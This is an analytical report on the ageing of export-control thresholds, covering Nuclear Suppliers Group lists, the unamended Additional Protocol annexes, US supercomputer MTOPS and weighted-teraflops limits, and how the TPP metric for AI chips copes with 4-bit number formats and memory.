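The Group adopted a more general fix in 2004, a "catch-all" rule. Its members must be able to control nuclear-related goods that are on neither list if the goods are, or may be, intended for a weapons programme. The rule makes omissions from the lists less dangerous, but only if an official or exporter has reason to suspect the buyer.

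### What the revision numbers count

The Group's trigger list reached its second revision in October 1995 and its fourteenth in 2019, an average of one every two years. The next revision took longer. The IAEA published it on 21 April 2026, together with the thirteenth revision of the dual-use list, according to slides the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presented that May.

| List | Period | Revisions | Average interval (years) |
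|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee's trigger list | 1974–2025 | 13 | 3.9 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list | 1995–2026 | 13 | 2.3 |
| Dual-use list | 1992–2026 | 12 | 2.8 |
| Additional Protocol annexes | 1997–2023 | 0 | none in 26 years |

The first row leaves out a 2009 correction of minor errors. Other counts are possible. For example, Goodman and Stern give 14 changes to the Zangger list by 2020. Starting the second row in 1978 would raise the average interval to 3.2 years because it would include the Group's long inactivity.

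The revision numbers are also a poor guide to how often the Group changes its equipment controls. Some changes never got their own number. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines*, an index of the series, includes modifications from 1994 that came between the first and second revisions. Each number also applies to the whole document, so some of the changes it covers may concern the conditions of supply. In 2013, for instance, the Group added a reference to the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection.

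Several years can now pass between official versions of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists. According to the Group's *Guidelines* page, it generally agrees on changes at its yearly meeting and posts them on its website, but it sends the accumulated changes to the IAEA for publication every three years. The 2026 revisions combine decisions from 2023, 2024 and 2025, so a change agreed in July 2023 took almost three years to appear in an official version.

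The number of kinds of equipment the Group has had to add is a better test of ageing. Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues (2023) tabulate ten additions to the trigger list since 1997. Their paper, *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes*, summarises a panel discussion at a joint meeting of two professional associations for nuclear safeguards.

| Year | Addition | Used in |
|---|---|---|
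| 1997 | Reactor internals | Reactors |
| 1997 | Heat exchangers | Reactors |
| 1997 | Neutron detectors | Reactors |
| 1997 | Complete systems for upgrading heavy water | Heavy water plants |
| 2000 | Systems for turning uranium dioxide into uranium tetrachloride | Uranium conversion |
| 2007 | Special shut-off and control valves | Centrifuge plants |
| 2013 | External thermal shields | Reactors |
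| 2013 | Neutron measurement systems for process control | Reprocessing |
| 2013 | Solidification or liquefaction stations | Centrifuge plants |
| 2013 | Ammonia synthesis converters | Heavy water plants |

The ten additions came in only four of the twelve revisions between 1995 and 2019, or one batch every six years on average. Two of the additions are for centrifuge plants. They cover valves that regulate the flow of uranium gas and stations that turn the gas into a solid or liquid as it leaves the plant. Another addition, for reprocessing, covers neutron instruments that track the fissile material in the tanks. All three are supporting equipment. The Group needed no new entry for faster centrifuges, despite the large gains in centrifuge output.

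Most of the additions have little to do with new technology. Power reactors had heat exchangers long before 1997, and producers have made heavy water with ammonia for decades. The Group was mainly filling in details that earlier drafters had left out or thought obvious. Only two revisions in 24 years added something for centrifuge plants or reprocessing.

The Group also revises existing entries. Its "fundamental review" of both lists from 2010 to 2013 produced 54 amendments, of which at most four were the new trigger-list entries of 2013. The rest must have reworded, corrected or removed existing text, or changed the dual-use list, whose entries are narrower and more technical. The IAEA document calls the trigger list "illustrative" and the dual-use list "definitive", so a small error in a figure matters more in the dual-use list. In 2025 the Group changed the temperature range for turboexpanders,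 turbines that cool a gas by letting it expand, because the old range did not match their actual operating temperatures.

After the review, the Group set up a permanent Technical Experts Group to keep both lists up to date. The experts also look for controls that cover too much. They discuss dropping items that have become too widely available to control, according to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP).

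Governments must then change national law, which adds further delay, and they may wait for the official text before doing so. In August 2023 the United States adopted changes that the Group had agreed in 2019 and 2022, according to WorldECR's *US amends EAR to conform with export controls agreed with NSG* (2023). A 2014 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security implemented decisions from as far back as 2005. Measuring the revision lag only to the date of the Group's decision can therefore understate it by several years, even for a leading member.

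### The annexes that nobody amended

Annex II of the Additional Protocol began as a copy of the trigger list. In February 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors endorsed a voluntary scheme for states to report exports of nuclear equipment. The Board used the Group's trigger list for convenience and updated its copy in December 1994 and March 1996. Negotiators then adopted that copy as Annex II almost without debate. Mayhew, in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, quotes Richard Hooper, then a senior IAEA official, who could not imagine a list that more experts had discussed at greater length.

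Delegations argued far more over Annex I because it was new. Early drafts included plants that recover tritium, a component of advanced nuclear weapons, but delegations disagreed about whether tritium was essential to weapons. The chairman proposed adopting only the activities everyone agreed on and leaving the rest for later amendments.

The copied list was out of date almost at once. The Zangger Committee had expanded its reactor and heavy water sections in May 1996, a year before the Board approved the model protocol. The Group added four items to its own trigger list in 1997, and Annex II has none of them. Annex II also leaves out transfers of technology, such as designs and know-how, which the trigger list covers.

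As of 2023 the Board had never amended either annex, and according to Goodman and Stern nobody had even made a formal proposal. If the Board has acted since, it did so after an interval of at least 26 years. The annexes' authors had expected something quite different. Most delegations at the negotiations in 1996 thought the lists would need updating from time to time, and the chairman said they would need review more often than the rest of the protocol. They disagreed over who should decide. Some wanted the Board to act alone, while others wanted the approval of the General Conference, where all IAEA members sit, or of each state with a protocol. Belgium's compromise, a committee of experts open to all members, became Article 16.b. The procedure is short:

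1. A member state or the IAEA's secretariat proposes an amendment.
2. The Board sets up an "open-ended" working group, meaning that any IAEA member may send an expert, even if it has no seat on the Board.
3. The group, which would normally work by consensus, sends the Board recommendations or a set of options. Its report has no legal force.
4. The Board accepts, revises or rejects the advice.
5. Four months after the Board adopts an amendment, it takes effect in every Additional Protocol at the same time.

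The last step spares each government a separate treaty amendment and keeps reporting duties the same everywhere. About three-quarters of the roughly 180 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements have an Additional Protocol in force, so amending the protocols one by one could take decades. But because amendments take effect automatically, a government that dislikes one cannot simply decline to ratify it, which gives states a reason to be careful. The panel noted that some states may fear having to change their national laws.

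The IAEA came closest to reviewing the annexes through Committee 25. The Board set up the committee in 2005, a year after US President George W. Bush called for one, to look for ways of strengthening safeguards. The committee had a two-year mandate and met six times. In 2006, at the committee's request, the secretariat prepared a paper on the agency's analytical capabilities. In it, the secretariat proposed that the committee ask the Board for a working group to review the annexes. A further note suggested that new activities and items might belong in them.

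The committee agreed on nothing, including the annexes. Mayhew blames the politics that drove it from the start. The timing was bad because the Board reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council in 2006 and many states were wary of giving inspectors more powers. The committee's broad agenda probably made agreement harder. Engineers could have reviewed an entry for valves, but here it was one of many proposals in a general argument about how far safeguards should reach, and any determined objector could prevent consensus.

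Governments never tried the Article 16.b procedure. Committee 25 was not the expert group that the article describes, so its failure does not show that the procedure cannot work. According to Sevini and colleagues, the secretariat and the member states would each prefer the other to act first. Goodman and Stern add that the passage of time has turned a simplified procedure into a significant hurdle.

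The voluntary scheme suggests that the procedure isn't the main obstacle. Changes to its list needed only the Board's approval, with no working group and no legal consequences for states, and the Board had updated it twice in three years. The secretariat has proposed no further updates since the model protocol was introduced in 1997. By 2022 few of the 35 participating states were sending reports, apparently because they regarded the protocol as a replacement. Both lists stopped changing at about the time reporting became a legal duty.

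### What the Vienna Center found missing

Mayhew's 2022 study for the Vienna Center is the most detailed public attempt to work out what the annexes lack. He considered 38 technologies and materials that the annexes either omitted or described in terms that might need changing. He wrote case studies of twelve, three for Annex I and nine for Annex II. For each of the nine, he described the item, its nuclear and non-nuclear uses, and why it mattered to inspectors.

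Mayhew gave priority to cases involving things that a state needs to make nuclear material, or that can exist only if nuclear material does. Mayhew took the distinction from Hooper, who used it in the 1997 negotiations. Tritium is a strong sign because it is rare in nature and making it in practice requires a reactor, while beryllium, a metal that reflects neutrons, is a weak one because a reactor builder can use something else.

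Tritium is missing because of the compromise over Annex I, not because the technology has changed. Its civilian market is small, mainly for luminous watches, gun sights and runway lights, but fusion power could enlarge it. Mayhew cites an estimate of about 300 grams of tritium a day for a planned demonstration plant. He suggests that states report facilities that specialise in extracting tritium or, alternatively, those that make the lithium-6 targets from which reactors produce it.

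Accelerator-driven systems are closer to what people usually mean by an outdated list. An accelerator fires particles at a target, releasing neutrons that can turn uranium into plutonium without a self-sustaining chain reaction. American scientists proposed the idea in 1947, but it became a plausible route for a proliferator only in the 1990s, when small accelerators became more powerful. A 1998 American analysis estimated that one system could make two kilograms of plutonium a year, and a 2013 Swedish report estimated three to four. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so one machine would need two to four years to make that much. The machine would be expensive, and it might be in a research institute outside any declared nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to take samples at other locations, but they first need to know which locations to sample.

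For reprocessing, Annex II focuses on Purex and has no entry for electrorefiners, the molten-salt alternative. A new entry would need care because gold and silver refiners also use them. Mayhew thinks heat shielding against radiation and a corrosion-resistant vessel could distinguish the nuclear kind.

The missing centrifuge valves have to withstand corrosive uranium hexafluoride and work under vacuum, which sets them apart from ordinary industrial valves. Any state building a centrifuge plant must make or import them.

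Two of Mayhew's other cases more closely resemble the problems with numerical chip rules. The first, a measure failure, is Annex II's exemption for reactors designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year, which keeps most small research reactors out of the export reports. A reactor running on thorium makes uranium-233 instead, which can also be used in a weapon, so the exemption could cover a thorium reactor of any size. The second is an entry that defines coolant pumps by an American engineering standard that has changed since 1997, so a supplier who follows the newer version may report the wrong pumps.

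The study also briefly considers items that may no longer need to be listed. High-purity graphite for reactors has become much easier to obtain, and Mayhew says experts might conclude that reports on it are no longer useful. But he looked mainly for omissions and left the question of which entries to delete to further research, so his count of 38 does not measure how much of the annexes has gone stale.

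Bringing Annex II into line with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's current trigger list would solve much of the problem, and Sevini and colleagues call this step "relatively low-hanging fruit". Five of the nine Annex II case studies, including the valves, concern items that the group had already added to its list. Nine of the ten additions in the panel's table are among Mayhew's 38 candidates. The update would not cover accelerators or tritium extraction, which fall under Annex I, and none of the ten additions is an electrorefiner.

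### How much the gaps matter

The main reason to think the annexes have aged well is that their central entries still apply. Mayhew himself says Annex II covers most of the technologies used for enrichment. States must still declare the manufacture of centrifuge rotor tubes and fuel-chopping machines, and report exports of them. Both annexes also cover laser enrichment, which is still not in commercial use. Neither Mayhew nor the two 2023 papers give an example of inspectors missing something because the annexes had no entry for it.

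Even a central entry can contain an outdated number. Annex II describes rotor tubes as between 75 and 400 millimetres in diameter, which matched the centrifuges of the 1990s. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has since raised its own upper limit to 650 millimetres. A state could argue that it need not report exporting a 500-millimetre tube, although the tube would serve the same purpose as a narrower one. The IAEA could reply that the entries only illustrate what "especially designed or prepared" means. Mayhew's symposium paper leaves open whether states should read the annex that way.

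The case for adding supporting equipment depends on how inspectors use suppliers' export reports, which they compare with what the importing state declares about itself. A state with a secret centrifuge plant will not declare the rotors it makes at home. But if it buys the valves abroad, the supplier's report could be the only official evidence that reaches the IAEA. Goodman and Stern note that such reports are particularly useful for countries without an Additional Protocol, about which the agency has little other information.

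This argument is sound, but it applies only to lawful trade. Khan's and Iraq's buyers concealed what their purchases were for, and a supplier who is deceived or complicit will not file an accurate report under any list. States also fail to report some items already in Annex II, especially parts for larger plants, and Sevini and colleagues blame some of this on vague descriptions. Clarifying existing entries might give inspectors as much new information as adding several new ones.

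The missing entries for centrifuge and Purex plants therefore deprive inspectors of useful corroboration, but a builder would still need many items that the annexes cover. The gaps are more serious for methods that the annexes barely address. A state that builds an electrorefining plant must at least declare the construction of its hot cells under Annex I, but no comparable entry covers an accelerator capable of making plutonium, so the IAEA may not learn of the machine until someone publishes a paper about it.

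## What happened to earlier thresholds for powerful computers?

The closest precedent for the AI chip rules is a set of American thresholds for high-performance computers, which the government revised about twice as often as the Nuclear Suppliers Group revises its lists. In 1991, the Commerce Department adopted the measure used for these thresholds, composite theoretical performance, which is expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Manufacturers had to calculate it for each computer and needed a licence to export any machine above the threshold. The department mainly wanted to control supercomputers and large servers. Engineers used these machines to design submarines, aircraft and nuclear weapons, but businesses and universities wanted them too.

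From January 1996 the threshold depended on the buyer. The government sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. The government essentially banned exports to tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which had about 50 countries, including Russia, China, India and Israel. At first, military buyers in those countries faced a lower threshold than civilian buyers.

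The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined these thresholds repeatedly in reports that share the main title *Export Controls*. The table takes its 1996 levels from GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), its 1999 levels from GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), and its February 2000 levels from *Export Controls*, testimony by GAO official Johnson (2000). The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) covers the next two revisions, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) covers the last.

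| Announced | Civilian buyers, tier 3 (MTOPS) | Military buyers, tier 3 (MTOPS) | Rise for civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level in 1993 | about 200 | about 200 | – |
| Between 1993 and 1995 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 7.5-fold |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 4.7-fold |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 1.8-fold |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 1.6-fold |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 1.4-fold |
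| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 3.0-fold |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold |

The first row is inferred from GAO's figures. GAO counted seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise in the threshold over eight years, which implies a starting level of about 200 MTOPS. That rise averages about 2.4-fold a year, or a doubling roughly every ten months.

The threshold for civilian buyers rose about 15-fold between July 1999 and January 2002, faster than computers were improving. The July 1999 level roughly matched a machine with eight Intel Pentium processors, which Intel expected to be on sale a year later. The January 2002 level matched a server with 32 of Intel's newer Itanium processors. The score per processor had risen roughly fourfold, from about 1,500 to 5,900 MTOPS. The rest of the increase, also fourfold, came from the government regarding a machine with more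 processors as an ordinary computer.

The revisions were also uneven. The government left the threshold unchanged for three and a half years after January 1996, then revised it five times in two and a half years. By October 1999, single processors from Motorola and AMD scored above 2,000 MTOPS, which was still the threshold for military buyers. This over-capture created a lot of paperwork. According to GAO, the government approved 4,092 high-performance computers for tier 3 countries between November 1997 and August 1999, but only 141 required a licence. For the rest, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department and wait to see if anyone objected.

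The government set the thresholds mainly according to which computers it thought it could control. In 1999 the White House told Congress that no threshold could separate militarily useful computers from harmless ones, because the armed forces used computers of every size. But the thresholds didn't always follow the evidence on what could be controlled. The Stanford University study that guided the 1996 revision had concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable, and officials could not explain to GAO why they had chosen 2,000 for military buyers.

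### Clusters and a failing measure

In August 2000, President Clinton raised the tier 3 threshold to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), published that December, concluded that the whole system was ineffective.

One reason was that a buyer could link many small computers, each below the threshold, into a cluster and have them work on parts of the same problem. The Commerce Department's technical advisers reported in May 1999 that people were building clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, confirmed this in February 2000. The best clusters therefore scored two and a half times the new threshold, although none of the computers in them needed a licence.

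Livermore estimated that linking computers into a cluster added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. The necessary software was widely available, and universities around the world taught people how to program clusters. GAO's examples included a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

A cluster's score overstated its usefulness, though, because it was the sum of its computers' scores and ignored the time they spent sharing out tasks and exchanging results. Livermore said clusters achieved up to about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel computers. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and manage the data by hand, which would be less of a problem in countries with plenty of cheap skilled labour. Clusters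 are also unsuitable for calculations that cannot be divided among separate machines, or that need an answer faster than a cluster can produce it, as in battlefield systems.

These limitations left room for disagreement even within the Defense Department. According to GAO, some of the department's technology officials thought clustering had made every control on high-performance computers ineffective, while the Defense Intelligence Agency thought countries of concern still faced significant obstacles.

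The government was warned in a classified 1994 study that advances in computing would seriously weaken the controls by the turn of the century, and GAO raised the issue of clustering in 1998. In January 2001, twenty months after the advisers' report, the government raised the threshold to 85,000, above the level of the known clusters. This ended the inconsistency of controlling a single machine when a cluster with a higher score was freely available, but clusters remained uncontrolled and would keep getting faster as their parts improved.

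The other problem was that MTOPS measured performance poorly. A computer's score depended heavily on its processor's clock rate, the number of cycles it completes each second. The score did not account for how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or move it around inside the machine. Two computers with the same real performance could therefore get different scores and be treated differently.

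Officials, manufacturers and academics met in December 1997 to consider whether MTOPS still worked. They found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its MTOPS score by a factor of two, but decided that the measure was good enough for single processors. They also advised the government to re-evaluate any such measure every two years. By 2000, GAO found that government and industry experts agreed MTOPS was no longer valid.

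Agreeing on a replacement was much harder. The Commerce Department's advisers considered counting processors, which would have avoided a revision each time processors got faster, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. They also considered a standard benchmark, a test program that measures how fast a computer actually runs. But the result changed with the operating system, and manufacturers feared that designers could get around any particular test. Neither method would have solved the clustering problem.

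Some experts wanted the threshold to move automatically. One proposal would have tied licences to a computer's place on a public list of the world's 500 most powerful machines. Sandia National Laboratory suggested that every six months the government identify the processors in mass production and set the threshold at a multiple of their performance. Critics doubted that the sales data for Sandia's index would be reliable, and one official objected that the index ignored national security. That last objection applied almost as well to the existing system, in which officials adjusted the threshold themselves to follow the market.

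### The forecast of 2002

Officials made the opposite mistake in January 2002, a year after the 85,000 threshold, when President Bush raised it to 190,000 MTOPS. His report to Congress, dated 28 December 2001, named ten companies and predicted that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that, as of May 2002, only Unisys was making one. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans, because there was little software or demand for such servers. A market research firm had no record of shipments in the first quarter of 2002.

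The forecast came from the industry. In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of computer companies and trade associations co-chaired by the head of government affairs at Unisys, had asked for a higher threshold. Industry representatives told Defense Department officials that the new servers would flood the market and that foreign competitors would take the business unless the threshold rose. Commerce officials looked at the companies' websites and held meetings, but did not formally study foreign supply. They told GAO that industry had made its case informally and that their department lacked the resources for formal studies.

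Judging by its own figures, the department could probably have waited to raise the threshold. In 2001 it received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved all but one. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year. If the old threshold had stayed for another year, American companies would probably have faced some delay and paperwork but lost few sales.

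It is less clear how much harm the early increase did. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's computing needs, so the change loosened controls on machines that could do almost all military computing. But the State Department argued that weapons designers could already do most of this work on uncontrolled computers, only more slowly. The Energy Department had concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. The civilian threshold had passed that level in July 1999.

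The 2002 mistake followed from officials' practice of basing thresholds on manufacturers' forecasts. They had set the 28,000 threshold just above the score of an eight-processor computer that manufacturers expected to sell in early 2001. Johnson had told a Senate committee in May 2000 that the government was relying on what manufacturers said they would mass-produce next, not on actual sales. A forecast can shorten the revision lag, or make it negative if the revision arrives before the products do. If the products are late, a revision meant to prevent over-capture creates an omission instead.

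### Reporting to Congress

Congress had tried to make such changes harder to get wrong. Under a defence act passed in November 1997, the president had to justify each increase in the tier 3 level in a report covering:

- how far computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries;
- every militarily significant use of such computers;
- how those uses would affect American national security.

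The same act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the notification level, but the change took effect only 180 days after his report reached Congress. Congress later cut this waiting period to 60 days.

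The 180-day wait before a new notification level took effect was too long, because the level changed about every six months. In February 2000 the president announced a level of 12,500 MTOPS. It took effect that August, the same month he announced 28,000. By the time the 28,000 level took effect at the end of February 2001, the government had already announced 85,000. The 28,000 level lasted only about three weeks, because the shorter waiting period for 85,000 ended on 20 March. The licence threshold for civilian buyers could rise immediately, so during these months exporters had to give notice of many sales that no longer needed a licence.

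Requiring the president to explain increases in a report did little to improve the decisions. GAO found all the reports from 1999 to 2001 inadequate, and none properly assessed the effect on national security. The August 2000 report mentioned 22 military uses, although a government-commissioned study listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new threshold. The president didn't need GAO's approval, and the increases went ahead.

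In 2000, the agencies mostly accepted GAO's technical criticism. GAO's proposed remedy was a panel of experts to review the whole system. The Energy Department agreed, but the Commerce and Defense Departments replied that the government was already studying the same questions. When GAO asked for documents describing this work, neither department provided any.

The departments' replies differed more in 2002. The Commerce Department rejected GAO's findings, arguing that mass-produced processors and clusters already offered widespread computing power even if the 32-processor servers were late. The State Department conceded that the president's report had gaps but thought high-performance computers could no longer be controlled effectively. The Defense Department did not answer the criticism directly and said it was reviewing the controls, including other ways to measure performance.

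The Commerce Department had one good excuse for keeping MTOPS, since the 1997 act required it. The United States also cited the act when it opposed a European proposal to drop MTOPS from the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of then 33 states that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Most members wanted to stop controlling computers altogether. Congress had written MTOPS into law at a time when experts were advising a review every two years.

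### Adjusted peak performance

The replacement took effect on 24 April 2006, more than five years after GAO's finding and more than eight after the 1997 meeting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops (WT). An exporter calculates it by multiplying each processor's peak speed with 64-bit numbers, in trillions of operations a second, by a weight and adding up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for other processors.

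BIS chose 64-bit arithmetic because MTOPS also counted operations on shorter numbers. Cheap processors had become good at those operations in order to handle sound and video, so their MTOPS scores overstated their value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. BIS gave vector supercomputers a higher weight because they came closer to their theoretical speed on many important problems. The new threshold was 0.75 WT, which an ordinary machine reached at 2.5 teraflops and a vector machine at about 0.83. BIS chose this level partly because China had already built clusters that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers.

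In 2002 the State Department told GAO that the Wassenaar members would never accept a measure based on adjusted gigaflops, because it would favour some manufacturers' designs. In December 2005 they accepted a threshold based on a similar measure, adjusted teraflops, eight months after the United States proposed it.

The change of measure also revealed that a rule on handling licence applications still contained a level of 500 MTOPS from a December 1993 decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" this number while raising the main threshold. A list can therefore go stale in one place even when officials revise it often, especially if the same quantity appears in several rules.

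Revisions of the new threshold have been slower. The Wassenaar members agreed on the first increase in December 2009, but the president did not send Congress the required report until February 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Decisions in 2011 and 2013 led to further increases, and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) covers the 2011 decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised the threshold from 8 to 12.5 WT.

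By early 2023, large commercial servers were close to exceeding the threshold of 29 WT. Banks, hospitals and other ordinary customers wanted these servers for their databases. The Wassenaar members had agreed in December 2021 to raise the threshold to 70 WT, the latest known value, which they thought would leave room for a few years' growth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) put the change into effect fifteen months later, on 14 March 2023.

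The threshold has risen 93-fold in 17 years, in at least six steps. That averages about 31 per cent a year, or a doubling roughly every two and a half years, compared with every ten months when the threshold was measured in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second).

The threshold still suits large scientific computers, but it reflects almost nothing of AI performance. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has low 64-bit speed, so it would score only about 1.3 WT even at the higher weight, less than 2 per cent of the current threshold. To control such chips, BIS needed a separate entry based on TPP, a measure that again counts operations on short numbers.

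## How do new number formats, memory and packaging weaken a numeric threshold?

Like the MTOPS score before it, TPP is a theoretical figure that an exporter calculates from a data sheet without running a program. It weights each operation by the length of the numbers, so a chip shouldn't score higher merely by using shorter ones. The weighting suited the chips on sale when BIS adopted it, but it suits some newer ones less well. TPP also leaves out memory and the links between chips.

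### The formulas

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced an earlier calculation, after companies complained that they could do it in several ways. The new formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Data sheets count that as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. If the two numbers being multiplied have different bit lengths, the formula uses the longer one. An exporter adds up the scores of all the processing units on the chip. If the chip handles several number formats, the exporter uses the format with the highest total.

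The H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers and about 990 trillion on 8-bit numbers:

- 16-bit: 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840
- 8-bit: 2 × 990 × 8 = 15,840

If a chip's speed doubles when the bit length halves, its TPP score stays the same. As a rough check on the scores, Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* reports an expert's estimate that a cap of 790 million TPP in the AI Diffusion Rule equalled nearly 50,000 H100s, or about 15,800 TPP each.

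The weighting also removes most of the 1,000-fold gain that Nvidia has advertised for 2016 to 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that this figure compares 16-bit arithmetic with 4-bit arithmetic on sparse data. In TPP, the gain is roughly 130-fold, from about 300 to 40,000.

The 2023 rule left one threshold without this weighting. Entry 3A991, which carries much lighter controls, covers chips that perform 8 trillion operations a second or more, whatever the length of the numbers. The AI unit in Apple's best phone chip of that year performs about 35 trillion. The entry therefore covers too many chips, which BIS could fix by using TPP there too and setting a higher threshold.

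Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that chipmakers use in all advanced processes. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 needs more than 270 square millimetres of applicable die area to stay below the 5.92 limit. This makes it expensive to replace one large controlled chip with many small ones.

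Paragraph c of entry 3A090 covers HBM with a memory bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of package or stack area. Wevolver's *What is High Bandwidth Memory 3 (HBM3)?* gives the bandwidth of an HBM3 stack as 819 gigabytes a second. With a footprint of about 110 square millimetres, the stack delivers more than 7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Del Sozzo and colleagues could find no public data on the exact areas, which makes it hard for outsiders to check a product near the limit. They conclude that the older HBM2 standard is generally exportable and that HBM2e and later standards are generally restricted.

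### When shorter numbers do more than double the speed

The weighting works as long as halving the length of the numbers exactly doubles the speed. The B200 fits this pattern, with a TPP of 36,000 in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

Its successor, the B300 or Blackwell Ultra, does not. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the speed of the version in Nvidia's eight-chip server as about 14,000 teraflops in 4-bit arithmetic and 4,500 in 8-bit, a ratio of 3.1. The version in the 72-chip rack is slightly faster, with a ratio of 3. The server version scores 56,000 in 4-bit arithmetic and 36,000 in 8-bit, and the exporter must use the higher figure. The B300 therefore scores 56 per cent more than the B200, although it is no faster in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic.

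AMD rates its MI355X at about 5,000 teraflops in 8-bit arithmetic and 10,000 in both 6-bit and 4-bit. The chip scores 40,000 in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic but 60,000 in 6-bit, because a 6-bit operation counts for more than a 4-bit one. For a customer who never uses 6-bit arithmetic, the higher score overstates the chip's performance by 50 per cent.

The doubling is only a rule of thumb, so chip designers have some freedom. A chip can move twice as many numbers over the same wires when each is half as long. But the circuit that multiplies two numbers shrinks by much more than half, so there may be room for extra multipliers if the designer can keep them supplied with data.

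These cases are mild measure failures, and they tend to make the rule cover too many chips because the highest score counts. They don't change whether the B300 or the MI355X is on the list, since both are far above 4,800. They matter more where a rule sets a high ceiling or adds up the TPP of many chips. A new threshold wouldn't help much, because the error differs from chip to chip. Separate thresholds for 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit speeds would work better, though exporters would have more to calculate.

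### Is a 4-bit operation worth counting?

How much the B300's extra score matters depends on how useful 4-bit numbers are. The usual 4-bit floating-point format has only sixteen codes, and its largest value is 6. That is too coarse for most AI models, whose numbers vary widely in size.

Shared scaling factors largely solve this problem. The chip groups numbers into small blocks and multiplies every number in a block by one stored factor. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, uses an 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers, and MXFP4, an industry standard, uses one for every 32. Each number therefore takes an average of 4.5 bits in NVFP4 and 4.25 bits in MXFP4.

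The 2023 formula doesn't mention shared factors. It refers to the numbers being multiplied, which suggests a bit length of 4. Counting the stored factor would raise the bit length to 4.5 for NVFP4 and the B300's score from 56,000 to 63,000. BIS could settle this with a sentence in the technical notes.

Scaling factors also make a 4-bit operation more useful than it used to be. The A100 of 2020 could do 4-bit arithmetic on whole numbers, but hardly anyone trained a model that way. In September 2025 Nvidia researchers reported training a model with 12 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 10 trillion words and word fragments, with most of the arithmetic in NVFP4. The model scored 62.6 per cent on a demanding test of general knowledge, the same as a version trained with 8-bit numbers. In March 2026 Nvidia released a much larger model, Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion parameters, also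 trained largely in NVFP4.

The evidence that 4-bit training works is good but comes mainly from the company that sells the chips. The researchers kept some sensitive parts of the 12-billion-parameter model in 16-bit arithmetic, which limits the benefit. If a training run did 85 per cent of its operations in 4-bit arithmetic and the rest in 16-bit, a B300 working at its peak speeds would be 26 per cent faster than a B200, about half the advantage that TPP indicates.

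TPP may also understate what older chips can do. Developers can store a model in 4-bit numbers and convert them to 16-bit ones just before multiplying. These still count as 16-bit operations under the formula, so the chip's score doesn't change. But the model takes up about a quarter of the space, so it may fit on a chip that was previously too small for it. In August 2025 OpenAI released a model with about 117 billion parameters, most of them stored in the 4-bit MXFP4 format, that runs on a single accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory. With 16-bit numbers it would have needed about 234 gigabytes. A software change can therefore make an old chip more dangerous without any new product for BIS to notice. This is a measure failure that leads to omission, and a new hardware threshold can't fully repair it because it affects chips already in use.

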